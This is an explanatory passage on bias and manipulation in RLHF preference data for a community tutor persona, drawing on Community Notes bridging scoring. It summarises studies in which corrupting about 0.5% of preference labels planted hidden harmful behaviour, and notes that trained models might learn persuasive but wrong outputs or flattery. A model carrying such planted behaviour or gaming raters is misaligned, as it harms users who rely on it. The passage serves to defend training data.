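A temporary mood can also affect many raters at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress could make raters favor immediate comfort and validation. The argument is mostly arithmetic. If people in a particular state cast a share f of the votes, and that state raises their probability of choosing a comforting reply by δ, that reply's overall share of the votes rises by f × δ. Collecting more votes under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift.

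Suppose 20% of Flint's votes come from members in exam week, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. A pair that would have split evenly now splits 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting reply, so the reward model scores that reply 0.12 higher. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, the ideal policy with β at 0.1 has a 77% chance of giving the comforting one.

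Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200, and judgments within each cluster have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The paper has no data from raters, and most of its evidence about strain concerns people who moderate disturbing content, so this is still a hypothesis. The study group could test it with little effort, because its database already has the time of every vote. The founders would show the same pairs in exam week and in a quiet week, then compare the results.

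### Is a narrow pool right for a local persona?

PRISM and Community Alignment are suited to general assistants with users around the world, but Flint's community has only 200 members. Adding votes from a national sample would make Flint more like every other tutor. A community that builds its own persona is entitled to give it a manner and jokes that outsiders dislike, and its members know better than strangers what they want from a history tutor.

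This defense is convincing for Flint's humor, tone and response length. It doesn't cover accuracy, since the study group's votes can't change the fact that the Depression was one of the causes of the war. It is also weaker where Flint's behavior affects people who have no vote, such as the students who will join next year.

The defense also assumes that the community has a shared taste, which a shared label doesn't guarantee. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each of their groups, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The results ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants. Members of a study group chose to join it, so they may agree more than that, but the founders would have to measure it.

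The raters can also be a narrower group than the community they are supposed to represent. Suppose Flint has 120 long-standing members who all prefer the joking reply A and 80 newcomers who all prefer B. Half of the long-standing members vote, but only a fifth of the newcomers do. The tally is 60 to 16, or 79% for A, and the Bradley-Terry gap is 1.32. If everyone had voted, A's share would have been 60% and the gap 0.41.

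The founders can correct this by giving each newcomer's vote two and a half times the weight of a long-standing member's. The 16 votes then count as 40, and A's share returns to 60%. This works only if the newcomers who voted resemble those who didn't. The 16 may be the confident ones, and weighting can't recover the opinion of a newcomer who felt humiliated and left. The founders should contact people who have stopped using Flint and ask them to judge a few pairs.

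To do any of this, the founders need to know something about each voter. When a member joined, how often she votes and whether she submits essays may be more useful here than demographics. The founders should collect little more than that, because a few personal details are enough to identify someone in a group of 200.

### A reward model for each group or rater

Training a separate reward model for each group, or even for each rater, is an obvious way to handle disagreement among raters that a single score hides, but the evidence for it is mixed. *P-GenRM* compares several methods on a part of PRISM that earlier researchers chose because people's tastes were likely to matter there. The models in this table all have 8 billion parameters.

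| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A language model as judge, knowing nothing about the user | 52.0% |
| The same judge, given the user's demographics | 53.0% |
| The same judge, given the user's past choices | 56.2% |
| Three earlier reward models that adapt to each user | 56.7% to 58.3% |
| One Bradley-Terry model for everyone | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, which adapts to each user | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging many scorings | 68.1% |

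One Bradley-Terry model trained on everyone's votes beat all three earlier methods that adapt to the user, even on data chosen to favor those methods. P-GenRM beat this pooled model, but by only two points before the extra scorings. Past choices helped the judge more than demographics did. Demographics helped very little, which fits the low agreement Ali and colleagues found within demographic groups.

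P-GenRM also sorts users into 50 groups with similar tastes. Its best result combined 16 scorings based on the user's own preferences with eight based on those of similar users. With only the similar users' preferences, accuracy fell to 57.7%, so they were a poor substitute for the user's own. Average accuracy across groups, counting each equally, was 65.2%, almost the same as across all the data, so the model was not less accurate for smaller groups overall.

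The benchmark from Ma and colleagues gives a different ranking. Two of the older methods that adapt to the user scored between 58% and 68%, and they clearly beat the fine-tuned Bradley-Terry model in two of the three subject areas. Another of these older methods scored close to chance in all three. The dataset has only one question from each user, so the researchers had to modify methods designed for several questions per user, and the comparison may not be fair to those methods.

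Flint's founders have far less data than these researchers. Their 3,000 votes from 200 members come to 15 per member, enough to estimate to within about 25 percentage points how often a member prefers a joke. If the founders split the votes by group in proportion to membership, they get 1,800 from long-standing members and 1,200 from newcomers. Both are below the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

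A single reward model that receives the rater's group as an extra input would waste less data. It could use all 3,000 votes to learn that wrong dates are bad, and use the differences between groups to learn that newcomers dislike jokes that mock them. The developers could then score any reply twice, once for each group.

Before relying on those scores, they should check that the groups differ. They could train one model on long-standing members' votes and another on the same number of newcomers' votes, then test both on votes from other newcomers. If the two models do equally well, splitting the votes by group hasn't improved the predictions.

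The founders need the separate scores to see which group a choice makes worse off. For a shopping assistant, the next step would be to give each group the replies it likes, but Flint is supposed to have the same values with everyone. In the slider example, dropping the joke lowers 60 members' scores by ten points each and raises the other 40 members' scores by sixty points each, a difference that didn't show in the 60 to 40 vote.

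The founders would still have to combine the two groups' scores to train one Flint. They could average the scores, which assumes a point means the same to both groups. They could choose the reply whose lower score is highest, which would let a small group block replies by exaggerating its dislike of them. Or they could favor replies both groups rate well, as X's fact-checking system, Community Notes, does with notes.

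## Community Notes: ratings that count agreement across camps

Community Notes lets volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes on posts they think are misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Researchers call this approach bridging. When Twitter launched the program in January 2021, under the name Birdwatch, it used a simpler rule that required at least 84% of a note's raters to find it helpful. Researchers warned that organized raters could abuse that rule, and Twitter replaced it.

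### The scoring model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, give the formula for the replacement. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

The constant μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The term i_u is the rater's leniency, and i_n is the note's quality. The last two numbers place the rater (f_u) and the note (f_n) on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. The model infers these positions from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, because people who share a viewpoint tend to like the same notes.

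Only the quality term decides which notes X shows. In the 2022 version, a note counted as helpful if its quality was at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Notes in between needed more ratings.

In this invented example, 40 people rate two notes on a post about a new tax. Thirty belong to a camp at +1 on the viewpoint scale and ten to a camp at −1. All 40 raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

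| | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all 40 | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 10% | 78% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A has the higher average, but the model attributes much of its support to viewpoint. Its terms add up to 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.45 = 1.0 for the larger camp and 0.2 + 0.35 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings. Note B's viewpoint term is zero, so X shows B but not A. With camps at +1 and −1, a note's quality is the midpoint between the two camps' averages, minus μ. The larger camp therefore can't win by sending more raters, which it could do under the Bradley-Terry model.

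The midpoint can't be calculated if only one camp has rated a note. Suppose all ten ratings come from the first camp, and all are "helpful". Quality and viewpoint must then add up to about 0.8, but any split of that total fits the ratings equally well. The model uses the split with the smallest total penalty, which is 0.15 times the square of the quality plus 0.03 times the square of the viewpoint. Because quality is penalized five times as heavily, that split is about 0.13 for quality and 0.67 for viewpoint, and X doesn't show the note. With equal penalties, the quality would be about 0.40, right at the threshold.

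Half of the notes in the pilot had four or fewer ratings. Wojcik and colleagues dropped notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten, fitted the model and gave the notes provisional labels. They then dropped raters who had written poor notes or whose early ratings matched less than 66% of those labels, and fitted the model again. This second round of filtering removed about half of the raters.

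In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of model were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans found the model's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful. Twitter used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's result may be partly luck. In the next survey, which also included notes that scored too low for X to show, the reduction was 26%.

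### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose that language models write notes alongside people, while only people rate them. Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at X. They also propose training the models on the ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, or RLCF. It would work in three steps:

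1. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of users would rate a draft note.
2. The system combines the predicted ratings to calculate the quality term that the note could expect.
3. Reinforcement learning uses that expected quality as the reward for the model that writes the notes.

Suppose the reward model predicts that a draft will get an average rating of 0.9 from the larger camp and 0.3 from the smaller one. With μ at 0.2, the draft's expected quality is 0.40. A second draft with predicted ratings of 0.70 and 0.65 has an expected quality of about 0.48, so it earns the larger reward even though the first draft has the higher average among the 40 raters (0.75 against 0.69). Li and colleagues also suggest letting raters explain their ratings in their own words, so that a model could revise its note immediately and learn from the criticism later.

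Li and colleagues name four risks. Models might learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong, since raters can't always spot an error. Notes might converge on a bland style that offends nobody. Human writers might lose interest if models write most of the notes, and raters might get more notes than they can judge. They suggest countering the blandness by also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments.

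X has since built part of it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes a "Community Writer", for which the community guides the choice of posts, the model's training and the information the model receives. AI writers as a group have supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes that X shows broadly, mostly on posts that no person had proposed a note for. The paper compares the Community Writer only with all other AI writers combined, and doesn't adjust for cost or for how many posts each writer sees. The growth is good evidence that AI writers extend coverage, but it doesn't show that training on ratings improves notes.

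*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model's notes on X. Raters found 13.1% of them helpful and 1.1% unhelpful, compared with 18.0% and 4.1% of human notes. The bland style that Li and colleagues feared might explain why fewer of the model's notes fell at either extreme. But the model posted its notes later and they got fewer ratings, which X's algorithm penalizes, so timing could also explain the result.

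*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) also uses the name RLCF, but its community feedback comes from citations of scientific papers, with no votes or bridging.

### What a persona's community could borrow

Flint's founders, who collect votes on pairs of replies, could use a version of the formula for preference pairs:

P(A beats B) = σ((q_A − q_B) + f_u × (v_A − v_B))

Here q is a reply's quality, v is its viewpoint and f_u is the member's viewpoint. The constant and the member's leniency cancel because they are the same for both replies.

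Suppose 60 long-standing members, at +1, choose a joking reply A over a plain reply B 73% of the time, while 40 newcomers, at −1, choose A only 5% of the time. In the pooled votes, B leads by a gap of just 0.17. The gap is 0.99 in A's favor among the long-standing members and 2.94 in B's favor among the newcomers. The difference in quality is the midpoint of those two gaps, which puts B ahead by 0.97. This gives the 40 newcomers the same weight as the 60 long-standing members, and even four newcomers would get that weight. The founders would have to decide whether they want to weight the groups equally regardless of size.

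They also have few votes for estimating everyone's viewpoint. Members average 15 votes each, not far above the Birdwatch minimum of ten, and at five votes per pair the group's 3,000 votes cover only 600 pairs. Instead of estimating 200 viewpoints, the founders could set f_u by hand, based on whether each member belongs to a group they already know, such as newcomers.

The study group may not have stable camps. The model will still find the line that best divides the votes, but that line might separate members who like long answers from members who like short ones, or reflect only noise. To check, the founders can fit the model with and without the viewpoint term and compare how well each version predicts held-out votes.

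Bridging also can't correct a bias that every camp shares. If 62% of regulars and 62% of newcomers prefer a reply that agrees with their thesis, the formula counts the whole preference as quality, so flattery could score very well.

The most serious difficulty is that a persona may be meant to take sides. Suppose 90% of one half of the group and 30% of the other half approve of Flint's blunt replies, while 65% of both halves approve of mild ones. Blunt replies average 60% across the two halves, so mild ones score higher, and training would gradually remove the trait the founders wanted most. The result also depends on who is in the rater pool. If everyone who rates Dobby owns cryptocurrency, praise of Bitcoin counts as quality, but with enough skeptics in the pool it counts as a viewpoint.

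So the founders should set Flint's bluntness in the constitution and use bridging only to choose among replies that are already blunt. For example, bridging could help them find jokes that both regulars and newcomers enjoy. They can't copy X's threshold, because X can leave a post without a note, but Flint has to answer every student.

### Busy accounts and organized votes

Community Notes has far more raters than any study group, but a small minority of them supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). The researchers ran X's published algorithm on the public records from 2021 to 2025 and varied which raters took part. They found that whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen very active people.

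Raters also choose which notes to rate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) tested the algorithm on simulated raters. When 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm wrongly hid only about 1% of the good ones. It made many more mistakes when raters differed in leniency or tended to pick notes from their own side to rate. Flint's founders can prevent some of these mistakes by assigning pairs to members at random.

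Some voting is organized. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that earned helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. This doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but Tow Center researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and one other.

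Fake accounts are a problem for any system that counts people, but the bridging model is particularly vulnerable to them. It treats new raters as neutral until they have submitted enough ratings, and approval from apparently neutral raters counts strongly towards quality.

### How few bad labels can matter

*SAFER* (2025) summarizes several studies of deliberately corrupted preference data. In one, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to plant hidden harmful behavior in a model trained with DPO. In another, reversing 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate the result. For Flint's 3,000 votes, 0.5% is 15, the average number per member.

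Those attackers chose their labels carefully. Random mistakes do much less harm. If 0.5% of voters press the wrong button on a pair that members split 75 to 25, the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks only from 1.10 to 1.09. So the founders needn't worry much about a few careless clicks, but 15 votes that all push the same way on one subject deserve attention.

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss the effects of corrupted training data. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) found that reward models trained on corrupted data were about as accurate on clean preference pairs as models trained on clean data alone.

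*RLHFPoison* (2023) offers some reassurance, because corrupting the reward model's data had a weaker effect on the policy trained with it. The study tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also assumed the attacker could see the whole dataset, which an ordinary member of a study group could not.

Public rankings of chatbots can be fragile too. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used a copy of the site's records, with about 1.7 million votes on 129 models, and found that hundreds of new votes could raise a model's rank. Five hundred votes would be about 0.03% of the total. The defenses that the researchers tested were not strong enough. Founders who choose between two almost equal versions of Flint by public vote should therefore expect that a small organized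 group could decide the outcome. The result doesn't show that 0.03% of bad votes would noticeably change a persona, because a rank can change with a tiny difference in score.

### Caps and reliability weights

Capping each rater's votes is the easiest way to keep a few raters from dominating the data. When five members cast 400 votes each and 500 cast two each, a cap of 20 votes per person cuts the five members' share of the data from two thirds to 9%. The cap discards 1,900 of the 3,000 votes, so the founders might prefer to keep every vote and give heavy voters' votes less weight. Either method works only if each person has one account. Sentient proposed weighting votes by stake to deal with extra accounts, whereas Li and colleagues recommend verifying that raters are distinct people and looking for coordinated accounts. A study group whose founders know the members can check the membership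 list.

Reliability weighting gives more influence to raters whose past ratings were informative. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater, ρ, to X's formula, replacing the note's quality with ρ times its quality. A rater whose votes closely follow quality gets a high ρ, and a rater who clicks at random gets a low one. For each rating, the method subtracts the constant, the rater's leniency and the viewpoint term, leaving a remainder d. The note's quality is then, apart from a small penalty:

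quality = sum of (ρ × d) / sum of ρ²

Suppose four careful raters each have a ρ of 1 and a remainder of 0.5, and two careless raters each have a ρ of 0.5 and a remainder of −0.3. The note's quality is 0.23 with equal weights and (2.0 − 0.3) / 5, or 0.34, with reliability weights.

Goyal and colleagues tested the method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. It needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the equal-weight model to reach the same accuracy. But they measured each model's accuracy against its own later estimates, so a model that was consistently wrong could have done well. To address this, they generated artificial ratings for notes whose true quality they had set. The bad raters they simulated ignored quality completely.

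| Share of bad raters | Error with equal weights | Error with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.107 | 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.111 |
| 30% | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| 50% | 0.324 | 0.204 |

With 30% bad raters, the weighted model did about as well as the equal-weight model would with 15%. The protection was weaker when Goyal and colleagues simulated organized groups voting down particular notes. Those notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than with equal weights, so most of the damage remained. They also acknowledge that a rater can earn a good reputation and then misuse it.

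Flint's members average 15 ratings each, which may be too few for the method to work. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's ratings in half and estimated the rater's reliability from each half. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50.

### When weights reward conformity

Weighting raters by how often they agree with the final result can also change how they vote. In September 2022, Twitter began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on a note, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between a rating and how well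 the note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes than other posts.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. The lower correlation could also mean that raters had started to judge notes on their merits, as Twitter wanted. The shift was larger among existing raters than among new ones, which suggests that the scoring rule had some effect, but a before-and-after comparison of a single change can't rule out other causes.

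One proposal gives more weight to raters whose votes differ from the model's predictions by a consistent amount, even if those raters disagree with the majority. This improved predictions of held-out ratings. Goyal and colleagues tested a similar weighting and found that it favored people with the most extreme views, because their votes are easy to predict. This is a serious problem for Flint, because a member who always picks the harsher reply is perfectly predictable, but her votes contain no information about whether the criticism is correct. Goyal and colleagues' own method avoids rewarding partisanship, but it still measures reliability by agreement with other raters after adjusting for viewpoint. An expert who spots an error that everyone else misses will lose influence unless the others eventually agree.

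Whichever weights they use, Flint's founders shouldn't show members a score for agreeing with the group, because members who want a good score would start voting for whatever they expect others to like.

### Audits and delays

The founders can check raters against known facts. X can't easily do this because any official list of true answers would anger one camp or the other. In one vote out of twenty, the founders could show two replies that differ only in a date, one right and one wrong. A member who casts 400 votes would face 20 of these checks, and someone clicking at random would have less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or more right. A member who casts 15 votes would usually face one check or none, so the checks are useful mainly for members who vote often. The checks catch careless voters, but not a faction whose members know the dates and vote together on everything else.

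Twitter published ratings after a 48-hour delay, which made them harder to copy. When it judged raters' reliability, it counted only ratings made before a note had a label, so nobody could earn a good record by repeating the known result. Delaying the notes would make them less effective. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite research in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours.

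A new version of Flint isn't urgent in this way, so the founders can hide the tallies while voting is open and wait two weeks before training on the votes. In that time, they can look for a sudden rush of votes on one subject and refit the scores without the ten most active members. If the refit changes which replies are preferred, they should collect more votes from everyone else before training Flint.
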